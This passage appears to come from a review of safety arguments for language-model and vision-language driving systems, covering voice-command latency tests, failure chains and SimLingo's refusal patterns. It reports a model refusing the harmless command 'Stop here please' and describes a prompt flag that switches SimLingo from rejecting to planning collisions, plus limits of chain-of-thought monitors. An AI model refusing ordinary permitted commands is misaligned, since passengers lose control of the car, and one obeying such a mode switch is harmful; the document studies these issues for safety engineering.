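Two answers with equal rewards each have an even chance, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Finally, the developers retrain the language model to produce answers that earn a high reward. This changes the model's parameters, so the carmaker can do it only if the developer sells retraining as a service. Even then, fine-tuning a model on seemingly harmless data could have unintended consequences, according to 2023 work by Qi and co-workers that Feakins and colleagues cite. A carmaker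 could instead train its own reward model and use it to pick the best of several outputs, but generating them may take longer, and a moving car needs quick responses.

### The argument about delayed steering

Feakins and colleagues draw their safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams the claims of a safety case as goals. The top goal places the language-model feature within a vehicle architecture and a defined domain of use. Below it, they concentrate on one hazardous event, steering too late, and give two possible causes. The model may fail to do what it should, which they call value misalignment and tie to ISO/PAS 8800, or it may respond too slowly, which they tie to ISO 21448.

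On the misalignment branch, the carmaker has to justify its choice of model, its evaluation of that model, and the guardrails around it. The choice needs upstream evidence, such as the developer's tests, and downstream evidence, such as trials with driving commands. The paper describes this approach as relatively untested. It marks the goal for evaluation and fine-tuning as incomplete because the models in its experiment made consistent errors, so a carmaker would first have to fine-tune them thoroughly for the car. The goal for a safety monitor is also incomplete because it is unclear how the monitor would operate.

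The missing monitor looks like the harder gap to fill. A monitor can check a speed command by comparing the requested speed with the limit. But catching a missed or mistaken steering command requires working out whether the driver wanted to turn, which is what the carmaker added the language model to do.

The latency branch relies on computing hardware, model selection, and continuous testing and monitoring. Feakins and colleagues also find this branch incomplete, because most of the models they tried were too slow for safe steering. They suggest others could reuse the argument for smaller or faster models.

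A carmaker could also remove most of the hazard by having conventional software decide when to change lanes and treat speech only as a preference. A late answer from the language model would then usually be a nuisance rather than a danger.

### How Talk2Drive turns speech into driving

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, introduced Talk2Drive at Purdue University in Indiana. They installed it in a 2019 Lexus with electronic control of the steering, throttle and brakes. The equipment list on their project page includes a 4G router.

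The speech recogniser Whisper converts spoken commands into text. Talk2Drive adds sentences describing the situation, such as the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead, the speed limit and the weather. It also adds a system prompt with worked examples and a record of the user's earlier commands and feedback. GPT-4, running on remote servers, then interprets the command and returns a short program. This program sets numbers that the car's conventional driving software already uses, including a target speed and how far ahead along its path the car aims when steering.

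The program must pass two checks before it runs. The first rejects any program in an invalid format, and the second rejects unsafe settings, such as a target speed above the limit.

Drivers tried Talk2Drive on highway and intersection layouts at a proving ground, and in a car park, with a person always in the driver's seat ready to take over. Cui and colleagues compared it with a simpler system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left". When drivers on the highway gave only mild hints, such as "I feel a bit motion-sick right now", they took over in 77% of trials with the keyword system and 31% with Talk2Drive. Drivers took over when they were dissatisfied with the driving, so these rates are better evidence of how well each system understood people than of how dangerous it was.

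Time to collision measures danger more directly. When the Talk2Drive car did not yield at an intersection, it averaged 0.94 seconds, below Cui and colleagues' safety threshold of 1.5 seconds. Human drivers averaged 1.14 seconds in the same situation, so the manoeuvre itself accounted for much of the risk.

### Thirty commands and four models

Feakins and colleagues made small compatibility changes to the published Talk2Drive code and ran it in a sandbox with its memory of earlier commands switched off. They gave each model the same 30 commands, ten each for highway, intersection and parking scenarios. A speaker read each command into a laptop's built-in microphone, Whisper transcribed it, and the model selected a script, such as one for stopping or changing lanes.

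The models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo (the default in the published code), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. The test measured how long the whole chain took and compared each chosen script with the one Talk2Drive's keyword rules would select. The distances below are calculated by multiplying time by a speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

| Model | Mean delay | Worst delay | Distance travelled (mean; worst) | Agreement with keyword rules |
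|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 55 m; 138 m | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 93 m; 136 m | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 110 m; 157 m | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (model stage only) | 105.07 s | 525 m; 3,152 m | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a reasoning model, which generates intermediate working before it answers. The authors abandoned a test of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, another reasoning model, because it responded too slowly.

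Whisper also introduced errors, with an average word error rate that ranged from 9% to 17% across the four runs. The rate reached 112.5% for the worst command. It can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words as well as wrong and missing ones.

The paper's sample commands show how these transcription errors affected the models' choices. In the Claude run, Whisper returned an empty string for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude selected a change to the left lane. In the Gemini run, Whisper transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you", but Gemini correctly selected the script for stopping. In the GPT-5.2 run, Whisper transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event" as a sentence in Welsh, but GPT-5.2 still selected the exit.

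The change to the left lane is arguably the most alarming result in the study, because the model had received no command. It is also one of the simplest to fix, since ordinary software can reject an empty transcript before it reaches the model.

### What the delay means in a moving car

A car at 30 m/s travels about 93 metres during GPT-5.2's mean delay. However, Cui and colleagues' system prompt for Talk2Drive describes a car whose adaptive cruise control and lane keeping are always on, and these functions can operate without waiting for the language model.

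The danger in a lane change is acting on an old request. If a driver says "move to the right lane" when there is a gap, a car approaching in that lane 5 m/s faster gains about 15 metres in 3.09 seconds. Conventional software that checks the lane again just before steering can cancel the manoeuvre, but a script that only executes the command cannot.

A command to stop is harder to protect in this way, because the passenger may be the only one who knows the reason for it. If she tells the car to stop because she has seen a child behind a parked van, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers another 43 metres before it begins to brake. In a car park at 5 km/h, it travels about 4 metres during the same delay.

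Some of this delay comes from outside the models. All four are closed models hosted by their developers, so the timings include network time and any queueing on the developers' servers. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the network round trip took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds of a GPT-4 stage lasting about 1.6 seconds, so eliminating network delay would have shortened that stage by a quarter at most. Speech recognition took about 0.3 seconds in those tests, compared with averages of 1.19 to 1.63 seconds in the York study. Some of the York delay therefore probably comes from the speech set-up and could be reduced without changing the language model.

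Response times for remote models also differ widely between studies. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (Henel, Werner and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for a voice assistant that passes a race engineer's commands to a driverless racing car. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 5.12 seconds on average, without speech recognition. In the York study, the same model's stage averaged at most about 0.64 seconds, because speech recognition took at least 1.19 of the 1.83 seconds. This eightfold difference suggests that the prompt, the connection and the state of the service matter as much as the choice of model.

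Henel and colleagues did better with Mistral 7B, a small open model, after fine-tuning it on 1,308 example commands. Running on a laptop's graphics processor, it took 1.39 seconds on average and classified 97.63% of the test commands correctly (329 of 337). A car at 30 m/s would still travel about 42 metres in that time, before adding any time for speech recognition. The accuracy may also overstate the model's ability, because GPT-4 produced much of the data by rewording a small set of commands, so the test phrases probably resembled the training phrases. But the result does show that a voice interpreter can work without a remote server.

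Tests in real vehicles are more demanding. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) describes a model that handles spoken commands inside a Lexus of the same type as Purdue's. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed models that instead plan the car's path from camera images. On an idle workstation processor, older driving networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds, while four vision-language-action models took between about 0.5 and 4 seconds. On a full-scale vehicle, the researchers ruled out the two candidates with the highest benchmark scores as too slow, and neither completed a trip when controlling the vehicle.

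Huang, Wan and colleagues judge a model by the 95th percentile of its delay, measured on the vehicle's own hardware in its working state. This is a better basis for a safety argument than a mean delay measured on a laptop. They also argue that fixing late output requires faster computing or a controller that tolerates old plans, not fine-tuning. However, cost may push carmakers back towards remote servers. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) explains that newer driving models need more computing power than current automotive processors can economically supply.

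Feakins and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are "entirely unsuitable" for automotive contexts, which is too strong a claim to base on two preview models tested over a remote connection. A 103-second reply is useless for steering, whatever the cause of the delay. But another of the 30 commands, "The game starts in 5 minutes", requires the car to head for the stadium, and a reasoning model that answered in five seconds could still handle it.

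### What agreement with the keyword rules measures

The keyword rules are a poor guide to what a driver wants. For "Please speed up", they select a change to the left lane. All four models also selected that script, so each gained a point for a lane change the driver had not requested. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rules select a change to the right lane. GPT-5.2 lost a point for adjusting the speed instead, although many drivers might prefer that response.

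Feakins and colleagues present the percentages as rates of agreement and accept that a disagreement may reflect a better understanding of the command. The comparison is also awkward because Cui and colleagues' drivers were less satisfied with a keyword system than with Talk2Drive. A model that scored 100% would therefore have reproduced the choices of the kind of system that drivers liked less.

To measure correctness, several people would have to list the acceptable actions for each command before the test, allowing more than one where drivers might reasonably differ. The test would also have to use the same recordings for every model. In this study, Whisper produced different text in different runs, so some of the gap between models may come from differences in transcription.

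The sample is too small to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 73% for 17 agreements out of 30, and 52% to 83% for 21 out of 30.

### Whether the refusal was a failure of values

When the speaker said "Stop here please" during the intersection commands, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request, while the other three models selected the script for stopping. Feakins and colleagues treat the reply as over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, usually because its safety training has made it too cautious. In a car, over-refusal can leave the vehicle moving when someone needs it to stop.

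Their reading is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the reply has other possible explanations that have little to do with values. The model may have treated the request as beyond its abilities, as a chatbot not connected to a car would. The prompt may have been unclear about the available scripts. Language model output also varies randomly, so the reply might not recur on a second attempt.

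Engineers could distinguish between the possible causes fairly easily by sending the same text a thousand times, rewording it as "pull over", and simplifying the prompt. With an open model, they could also compare versions from before and after safety training. Over-refusal would be the likely cause if only the safety-trained version refused.

Under ISO's definition, the reply counts as misalignment whatever the cause, because the driver expected the car to stop and the model did not select a stop. But the remedy is to replace the model or train it further if the cause is over-refusal, and to clarify the prompt if the cause is unclear wording.

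The carmaker also has to decide what the software does after a refusal. In Cui and colleagues' design, the format check discards any output that isn't a valid program, and the system takes no action. This is sensible when the model returns a garbled request to accelerate, but after "Stop here please" it means the car keeps driving. A safer design would let the passenger stop the car through a keyword rule or a physical button that bypasses the language model. The keyword rules handled this command correctly, despite their faults.

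A car should sometimes override its passenger. If a passenger says "stop here" on a level crossing, the car should clear the tracks before stopping. Somebody has to write down when the car may do this, which is a question of value specification. A test that counted every refusal as an error would wrongly penalise the car for clearing the tracks first.

### What thirty commands can establish

Feakins and colleagues say they set out to show that such failures can occur, and do not claim to estimate how often they would arise in everyday driving. One failure is enough to show that they can occur. The refusal would also refute any claim in a carmaker's safety case that GPT-3.5 Turbo always acts on a command to stop in this system.

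A safety case usually also needs a refusal rate. One refusal in 30 commands gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 17%. This interval assumes the commands are a random sample of what drivers say, but they were chosen to cover a range of situations. For a model that never refused in 30 commands, the formula in the previous section gives an upper bound of about 10%, which is too high to be reassuring about a command to stop.

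A carmaker would need about 30,000 trials without a refusal to show that a model refuses fewer than one in 10,000 stop commands. A computer could run these as text in about 17 hours, at two seconds per trial. The carmaker would then need separate trials with voices, engine noise and a real microphone, which take much longer.

### A voice command that caused a crash

According to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026), a Lynk & Co car in China hit a highway guardrail on 25 February 2026. The driver had asked it to turn off the interior reading lights, but the voice system turned off the headlights. Global Times reports that attempts to turn the headlights back on failed. Owners who tried other brands found signs of similar weaknesses, according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. The software may not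 have included a large language model, so the crash is evidence about voice control in general.

Lynk & Co responded with an update that lets drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of guard.

Chinese regulators want to extend the principle to voice control of high-risk functions such as headlights, braking and steering, City News Service reports in *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety*. While the car is moving, the planned standards would prevent a spoken command from switching off such a function automatically, or would require a second confirmation and a physical action such as pressing a button. A separate mandatory standard will require physical controls for 19 functions from July 2027, according to The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026).

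A confirmation step could well have kept the headlights on. It would not help when a model refuses to stop, and requiring confirmation for stop commands too would lengthen the delay. A physical stop control would help with such a refusal if the person who wants the car to stop can reach it.

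## Reviews of foundation models in autonomous driving

Feakins and colleagues began with a hazard, late steering, and worked back to the language model. Researchers who build or test driving software usually begin with the models, and their reviews have less space for safety because they also cover accuracy, datasets and computing costs.

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives safety more space than most reviews do. Eleven software researchers in Luxembourg, Singapore, China, Japan and Canada wrote the review, which they call an initial roadmap. They released it in April 2025, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published a revised version a year later.

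### Two search results on hallucination

Wu and colleagues searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for papers from January 2020 to January 2026 whose titles contained both a term for a foundation model, such as "large language model", and a term for driving, such as "autonomous vehicle". They then screened titles and abstracts by hand, excluding work on drones and general robotics and most preprints, with exceptions for company reports, datasets and benchmarks. They don't report how many papers remained or claim to be exhaustive. Their published search terms omit "vision-language-action model", so the search would miss a paper whose title used only that term for a foundation model.

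The search found very little on safety topics. Combining "autonomous driving" with "hallucination", the term for false or nonsensical model output, produced two results. For topics like this, including alignment, Wu and colleagues replaced the driving terms with the topic itself, which brought in papers on language models in general. That was a sensible way to fill the gap, but some of the resulting evidence has little to do with cars. For example, they list a lower risk of hallucination as a benefit of pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its parameters. The study they cite tested models that summarise text, so it does not show that pruning would make a driving model less likely to detect pedestrians who aren't there. Wu and colleagues call for large studies of how pruning and other forms of compression affect driving models.

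### From a decision about data to a crash

The roadmap has three dimensions. The infrastructure dimension covers data, computing hardware and development tools. The vehicle dimension covers perception, planning, control and conversation with passengers. The practical dimension covers deployment, alignment, ethics and code written by language models. Wu and colleagues connect the three in a table of eight chains, each linking an infrastructure decision to a risk in the vehicle and then to a failure on the road.

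One chain starts with a dataset that contains too few people of some ages, sexes or skin tones. The car's detector then misses people in those groups more often, and they suffer more accidents. Researchers can measure the detector's bias with the equal opportunity difference:

$$\mathrm{EOD} = \mathrm{TPR}_A - \mathrm{TPR}_B$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in a group whom the detector finds. If it finds 96% of adults and 90% of children (invented figures), the difference is six percentage points. This difference does not measure how many more children the car would hit, because the camera records each child in many frames. A few good detections may be enough to avoid a collision, but the detector could also miss a child in dark clothing in every frame.

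Wu and colleagues found that earlier work mostly examines only the detector. They propose simulated scenarios in which only the pedestrian's age, sex or skin tone changes. Engineers would compare how much room the car leaves, how often it breaks a rule and how often someone has to intervene, and repeat the comparison for each software release. Safety engineers could use the results directly because they concern the car's behavior around people.

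Other chains involve hardware and code. An attacker who controls a car's operating system might steal the model or feed it false sensor data. Chip designers can protect against this with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area where a model can run even if the operating system is compromised. But researchers have often tested prototypes for cars on light data streams such as GPS, which are much easier to protect than data from several cameras and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Wu and colleagues mention safety cases only once, when they call for standard ways to verify which hardware and software a car is running so that safety cases can include this evidence.

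The roadmap's classification of existing systems is less dependable. It lists Talk2Drive under "full adoption" of foundation models and describes it as end-to-end control. But in Talk2Drive, which Cui and colleagues built, GPT-4 only chose settings for conventional driving software, and a program checked those settings before the car used them. An engineer who relied on the roadmap's label would miss the design's most useful safety feature.

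### A ghost pedestrian and a misread sign

Wu and colleagues describe a chain in which an infrastructure decision, using a foundation model without checking its output against other sensors, creates a risk of hallucination in the vehicle, such as "ghost objects", which leads to phantom braking on the road. For example, a vision-language model might report a pedestrian on an empty road, causing the car to brake hard and a van to run into it from behind.

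They also adopt a classification of hallucinations by Chakraborty and co-workers, which judges an output on four properties:

- compliance, meaning that it respects hard constraints such as traffic law;
- desirability, meaning that it does well on soft constraints such as comfort and fuel use;
- relevancy, meaning that it keeps to the driving task;
- plausibility, meaning that it is well formed.

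Suppose a model reports "There is a pedestrian ahead" when the camera image shows none. The statement is relevant and plausible, but as a description of the image it fails on compliance, for which the suggested measures include tests for objects that are not in the picture. If the same error leads to the plan "brake now", the plan may break no rule, and the error might show up only as poor desirability. The roadmap's summary of measures for planning also places the rate of unsafe actions under desirability. A safety engineer would object, because desirability covers soft constraints, which a planner may trade against each other.

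The error can also start outside the language model. In many systems, separate perception software describes the scene, and the model relies on that description without checking it. If the description includes a pedestrian who isn't there, the model's output can be wrong even when its reasoning is sound. Wu and colleagues discuss this as a separate challenge and recommend a single model that learns directly from raw camera, lidar and radar data. Such a model wouldn't depend on a separate description, but engineers would also lose the chance to check that description for errors.

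For hallucination, they recommend grounding, or checking the model's statements against raw sensor data. If the lidar finds nothing where the model reports a person, the car can ignore the report. But the lidar can also miss a real child, and the check would then cancel the braking needed to avoid hitting her. If the detector used for checking misses children more often than adults, the bias described in one chain makes the remedy for another more dangerous to children. The table doesn't show this interaction because it treats each chain separately.

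Wu and colleagues also count misread signs as hallucinations. Suppose the model reads a 30 km/h sign as 80. Lidar measures distance, which is little help in reading a number printed on a flat plate, so the car would probably have to check the reading against a stored map. The same mistake could plausibly have at least three other causes. The training data may have lacked signs in heavy snow, an engineer may have compressed the model too far, or an attacker may have injected a false image. An engineer who sees only the "80" cannot tell which cause is responsible, and each needs a different fix.

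A fault tree for the speeding car would show all four causes together, so engineers could look for a safeguard that covers several of them, such as a speed cap taken from the map. The roadmap's table is closer to a failure modes and effects analysis, but it has no likelihoods, severities or defined operating environment. It would make a good checklist for a team starting that analysis.

### The standard the roadmap invokes

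The ghost pedestrian can appear without any part failing, so it falls under ISO 21448, which Wu and colleagues do not discuss. The only vehicle safety standard they mention is ISO 26262. They note that few computing platforms for self-driving cars meet its strictest level, ASIL D, and name NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor as one that does. They also cite a survey by Tian and colleagues for the view that frameworks such as ISO 26262 mainly suit conventional rule-based systems and may need updating for foundation models.

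This leaves out much of the updating ISO had already done in ISO 21448 and in ISO/PAS 8800, which appeared four months before the first version of the roadmap. ISO/PAS 8800 contains little about language models, so there is still a case for revision, but any revision would need to start from the current documents.

Wu and colleagues set one target that could be used directly in a safety argument. They want compressed models to respond within 500 milliseconds on complex driving tasks. This threshold, taken from Tian and co-workers, is about a sixth of GPT-5.2's average delay in the York experiment. Wu and colleagues set no comparable figure for hallucinations or alignment.

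### Safety in four other reviews

*A Survey for Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 40 papers at a time when most of the research ran in simulation. It devotes one paragraph to hallucination and harmful output, which includes a collision rate of 0.44% for GPT-Driver, a planner based on GPT-3.5. That rate was higher than for other methods. GPT-Driver's developers tested it on recorded drives, so the figure is the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

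The same paragraph describes reducing hallucination by asking a model questions it lacks the information to answer and instructing it to reply "I don't know". This could be more useful in a safety case than a slightly better average score, because conventional software can take over when the model declines to answer.

*Foundation Models for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Oksuz, Buburuzan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 methods for planning a car's path. It compares their designs, capabilities, limitations and the openness of their code and data. The abstract does not list safety as a separate criterion, but openness affects safety assurance because a carmaker can inspect and retrain an open model itself.

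*Foundation models for autonomous driving* (Fourati, Jaafar and colleagues, 2026) is based on a search of five databases for work from January 2019 to October 2025. It names "safety alignment and verification" as a key challenge, but discusses safety assurance in a single paragraph. The problems listed there are unfamiliar conditions, model outputs that conflict with physical limits, and the difficulty of proving anything about an end-to-end system. The proposed remedies are runtime monitors, rule-based governors, fallback planners and emergency braking, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

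The order of Fourati and colleagues' research priorities is harder to defend. They place certification frameworks for model-driven control three to ten years away, but their own list of deployments includes Tesla's FSD v12, an end-to-end learned driving system that a human driver must supervise but that already runs in a large fleet.

*Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) is the only one of these reviews devoted entirely to safety. It covers three generations of driving software. For modular systems, it discusses redundant sensors and formal verification. For end-to-end systems, it discusses planning models with interpretable cost maps, and simulation with world models, which predict how a scene will develop. For vision-language-action models, it discusses guardrails such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps that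 can be compared with driving regulations.

The evidence gets weaker along this sequence. A proof about a braking rule holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but a written chain of thought may not describe what produced the car's movement. Wang and colleagues cite Turpin and co-workers on this problem. A model could generate "the light is red, so I will stop" while the car still rolls forward, so a monitor would have to check the car's movement as well as the text.

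| Review | Works covered | Space given to safety | What "alignment" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | About 250 references | All three dimensions, with eight failure chains | Human intentions and values |
| Fourati and colleagues | Search of five databases, 2019 to 2025 | Two of eight open issues | Images and text; driver preferences; human values |
| Gao and colleagues | More than 40 papers | One paragraph on hallucination and harm | Sensor data and text; training on human feedback |
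| Oksuz and colleagues | 37 planning methods | No separate criterion in the abstract | Term absent from the abstract |
| Wang and colleagues | 97 references | The whole review | Reasoning that follows driving regulations |

### What driving researchers mean by "alignment"

One common technical use of the word has nothing to do with what people want. Gao and colleagues describe CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It turns an image into a list of numbers, $u$, and a caption into another list, $v$, and training raises their cosine similarity when the two belong together:

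$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A model is well aligned in this sense if it places a photograph of a stop sign close to the words "stop sign". Poor alignment of this kind could cause the misread speed limit. But a car whose model aligns images and text very well could still recognise a stop sign and drive past it.

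Fourati and colleagues use "alignment" in this sense when they explain vision-language models. Later they propose virtual assistants that "align with drivers' individual preferences". A car that follows closely because its owner prefers it would be aligned with its owner, even if the driver in front objected. The review then calls value alignment an open problem and states that multimodal models lack moral grounding. It uses "safety alignment" in yet another sense, to mean reducing hallucinations, verifying outputs, and having the model abstain when it is uncertain, which most engineers would call reliability.

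Wang and colleagues use traffic law as the standard for safety. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which catalogues over twenty models, comes close to another meaning of safety with its goal of "socially compliant" vehicles. This seems to include the expectations of other road users, which the law only partly covers.

Wu and colleagues come closest to using "alignment" as alignment researchers do. They define it as making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions and values, and report that little research has applied this to driving. They divide the work into forward alignment, which shapes the model during training through human feedback, and backward alignment, which tests the result. They also want methods that keep a model aligned while the car is moving, but say these are hard to design because the model must respond quickly.

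Wu and colleagues cite work by Xie and co-workers showing that foundation models can score unexpectedly well on these tests by using general knowledge instead of visual input. For example, a model can correctly answer that a car should slow down near a school without using the image. A tester could check for this by removing the image and seeing whether the score falls. A later section covers driving safety benchmarks in more detail.

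### Which gaps are about goals

Most of the gaps these reviews identify are engineering problems. Everyone agrees that a car should detect pedestrians, read speed limit signs correctly and respond in time, but it is hard to build such a car and show that it works.

The distinction between hard and soft constraints shows where questions about goals begin. Engineers can write a planner's task as choosing the path $\tau$ that solves

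$$\min_{\tau}\ \sum_i w_i\,c_i(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_j(\tau)\le 0 \text{ for every } j$$

The costs $c_i$ might be journey time and discomfort, and each weight $w_i$ sets how much that cost matters. The conditions $g_j$ are limits the car may not cross, such as the speed limit or a minimum distance from a cyclist. Better engineering can find a better path and estimate the costs more accurately, but the carmaker still has to decide how wide the gap to the cyclist should be and how much extra risk to her is acceptable to save a passenger a minute.

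Wu and colleagues describe the command "drive aggressively" in two ways. In their table of failure chains, they list it as an adversarial prompt and treat a system that accepts it as having weak safety alignment. In their discussion of personalisation, they describe it as a passenger's preference that a language-model planner can follow, although they add that such flexibility raises safety concerns. Both descriptions could be right, since brisk acceleration within the speed limit may be a preference and tailgating is not. But a red team can't say whether an attack succeeded until someone decides which behaviours count as preferences.

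Wu, Fourati, Gao and their respective colleagues all recommend human feedback, but its effect also depends on whom developers ask. Passengers are easier to survey after a trip than the pedestrians they passed. A model trained on passengers' ratings could learn to leave pedestrians less room, because passengers would mostly notice the time saved. Gao and colleagues suggest aligning models with examples of human driving as the last stage towards safety, but those examples would need careful selection because human drivers sometimes speed.

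The roadmap's most direct treatment of goals is its proposal for moral testing. Wu and colleagues recognise that a moral choice may have no single correct answer, which leaves testers without an oracle. They point to metamorphic testing, in which a tester compares the car's behaviour in two related scenes. For example, the tester replaces an adult at a crossing with a child, keeps everything else the same, and requires

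$$m(\text{child}) \ge m(\text{adult})$$

where $m$ is the distance the car leaves. The tester does not need to know the right distance to spot a car that gives children less room. However, a car that passes everyone at 20 centimetres would satisfy the condition, so the test can only supplement ordinary safety limits.

The tester also has to choose the principle. Few people would object to giving a child at least as much room as an adult, but people would be more likely to disagree about how to divide risk between a passenger and a cyclist who has ridden through a red light. Wu and colleagues call for larger sets of such tests but do not say whether carmakers, regulators or the public should choose the principles.

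## Safety arguments for vision-language driving models

A carmaker that wants to put a vision-language model on the road needs a safety case for that particular system. Two studies attempt parts of this work. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues at York University in Toronto and Japan's National Institute of Informatics wrote a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator (*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, 2026). Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues in Gothenburg tested how well three general-purpose vision-language models report what is on the road (*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, 2026).

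### How SimLingo turns images and words into driving

SimLingo is a driving model from the company Wayve and the University of Tübingen. It receives a camera image, the car's speed, directions and a text prompt (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SimLingo*). The directions can be GPS points or a phrase such as "turn left". The model first writes a short commentary on what the car should do and why. It then predicts the car's target positions at quarter-second intervals, which set the speed, and points along the path at one-metre intervals, which set the steering.

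If developers train a vision-language driving model on recordings of an expert driver and add matching instructions afterwards, the model can ignore the instructions, because the image may already predict the action, as a red light predicts braking. To prevent this, Renz and colleagues created a task called Action Dreaming. They computed several alternative futures for the same image, such as speeding up, moving onto the pavement or driving into a traffic cone, and paired each with its own instruction, so that the correct output depends on the words.

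Some of the instructions given to SimLingo are deliberately dangerous, and a switch in the prompt, the Dreamer flag, sets how the model should treat them. When the flag is on, SimLingo should plan whatever the instruction asks for, even a crash, but the plan is never executed. When the flag is off, it should reject unsafe instructions. The flag was on in half of the Action Dreaming training examples.

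This makes the flag safety-critical, because turning it on changes the model from refusing to hit a cone to planning to hit it. Yu and colleagues assume in their hazard analysis that SimLingo is in "action mode", which presumably excludes dreaming. A carmaker would have to show that nothing on the road could turn the flag on. It could also retrain the model without the flag-on examples, but the model would then follow instructions somewhat less closely.

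### From a hazard analysis to two patterns

Yu and colleagues' method, RAISE, begins with hazard analysis and risk assessment, the ISO 26262 procedure for finding and rating hazards. They list five functions for SimLingo: processing camera information properly, reaching the destination, commenting on the driving, aligning the action space, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They also list nine situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping, and reversing.

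The analysts then ask what would happen if each function failed in each situation, which gives 45 combinations even if each function can fail in only one way. They rate the resulting events by severity, likelihood and controllability, and set a safety goal for each top-priority hazard. This covers far more than the delayed-steering argument by Feakins and colleagues, which followed a single hazardous event.

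The list of situations fits driving in general better than it fits SimLingo. When Renz and colleagues told the model to make a U-turn, it could not, because it had never seen one in training. None of the five instruction types in their Action Dreaming test involves reversing. SimLingo might therefore pass a test of rejecting dangerous U-turns only because it cannot make any, and that result would no longer be valid once someone trained it to make them.

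Yu and colleagues extend the standard procedure with "safe events", which record what should happen when a user gives a safe instruction. They give these events no risk rating because they see no hazard in them. That is hard to defend, since ignoring a safe instruction such as "Stop here please" can be hazardous. They want SimLingo to accept safe instructions because it must reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points, but that is a concern of the simulator's scoring system.

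From this analysis, and from scenarios for a similar system called LMDrive, they derive two argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation. A pattern is a reusable argument with placeholders that an engineer fills in for a particular system. The Reject Instruction pattern argues that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the Accept Adequate Instructions pattern argues that it carries out safe ones. The pairing is the best idea in the paper, because a car that refused or obeyed every instruction would satisfy only one of the patterns. To satisfy both, a developer has to show that the car can tell dangerous instructions from safe ones.

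### One branch from top claim to evidence

The branch on refusal runs as follows.

1. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its stated context is the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as the sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.
2. The argument divides this claim among SimLingo's main functions.
3. One of the resulting claims is that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions.
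4. Narrower claims apply this to each driving situation, such as an intersection, where a dangerous instruction could lead to a crash.
5. The evidence for each narrow claim comes from SimLingo's documentation and outputs.

The weakest step in RAISE is the last, in which the engineer finds a suitable item in the system's documents for every lowest-level claim. The written procedure does not cover claims with no such item, although Yu and colleagues expect breaking down the claims to expose remaining safety deficits. For refusal, the obvious document is the SimLingo paper, which describes how its developers trained the model to reject unsafe instructions but reports no rejection rate.

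Renz and colleagues do report a 72.96% success rate on Action Dreaming with the flag on. This averages five types of instruction, one of which is driving towards or into objects, so part of the score rewards planning a collision. The test is also open-loop, meaning that the researchers score the planned movement without executing it. A lane change succeeds if the planned path ends closer to the instructed position than to the expert's, so a plan that ends just over halfway into the new lane would pass.

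The labels used in refusal training may also be unreliable. To decide whether an instruction was safe, Renz and colleagues replayed the recorded traffic on fixed paths and checked for collisions over the next ten time steps, or about 2.5 seconds if the steps match the dataset's four frames per second. Other drivers in the replay cannot react, so a merge may count as a crash even if a real driver would have slowed down to make room. This error would make the model too cautious. The check may also end too early to catch some crashes, so a merge that causes one after four seconds may count as safe, which would make the model too permissive.

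SimLingo's driving results are a problem for the top claim as well. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes of about 150 metres each, it completed 67% without an infraction. Those routes pack in difficult situations, so the failure rate in ordinary traffic would be lower, but one failure in three is a poor basis for "sufficiently safe". SimLingo's other headline result, a driving score of 85 out of 100, is no better as safety evidence, because of how CARLA calculates it for each route:

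$$\text{score} = \text{percentage of route completed}\times\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty factor, which is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, one point more than a car that also finishes but runs two red lights and hits nobody.

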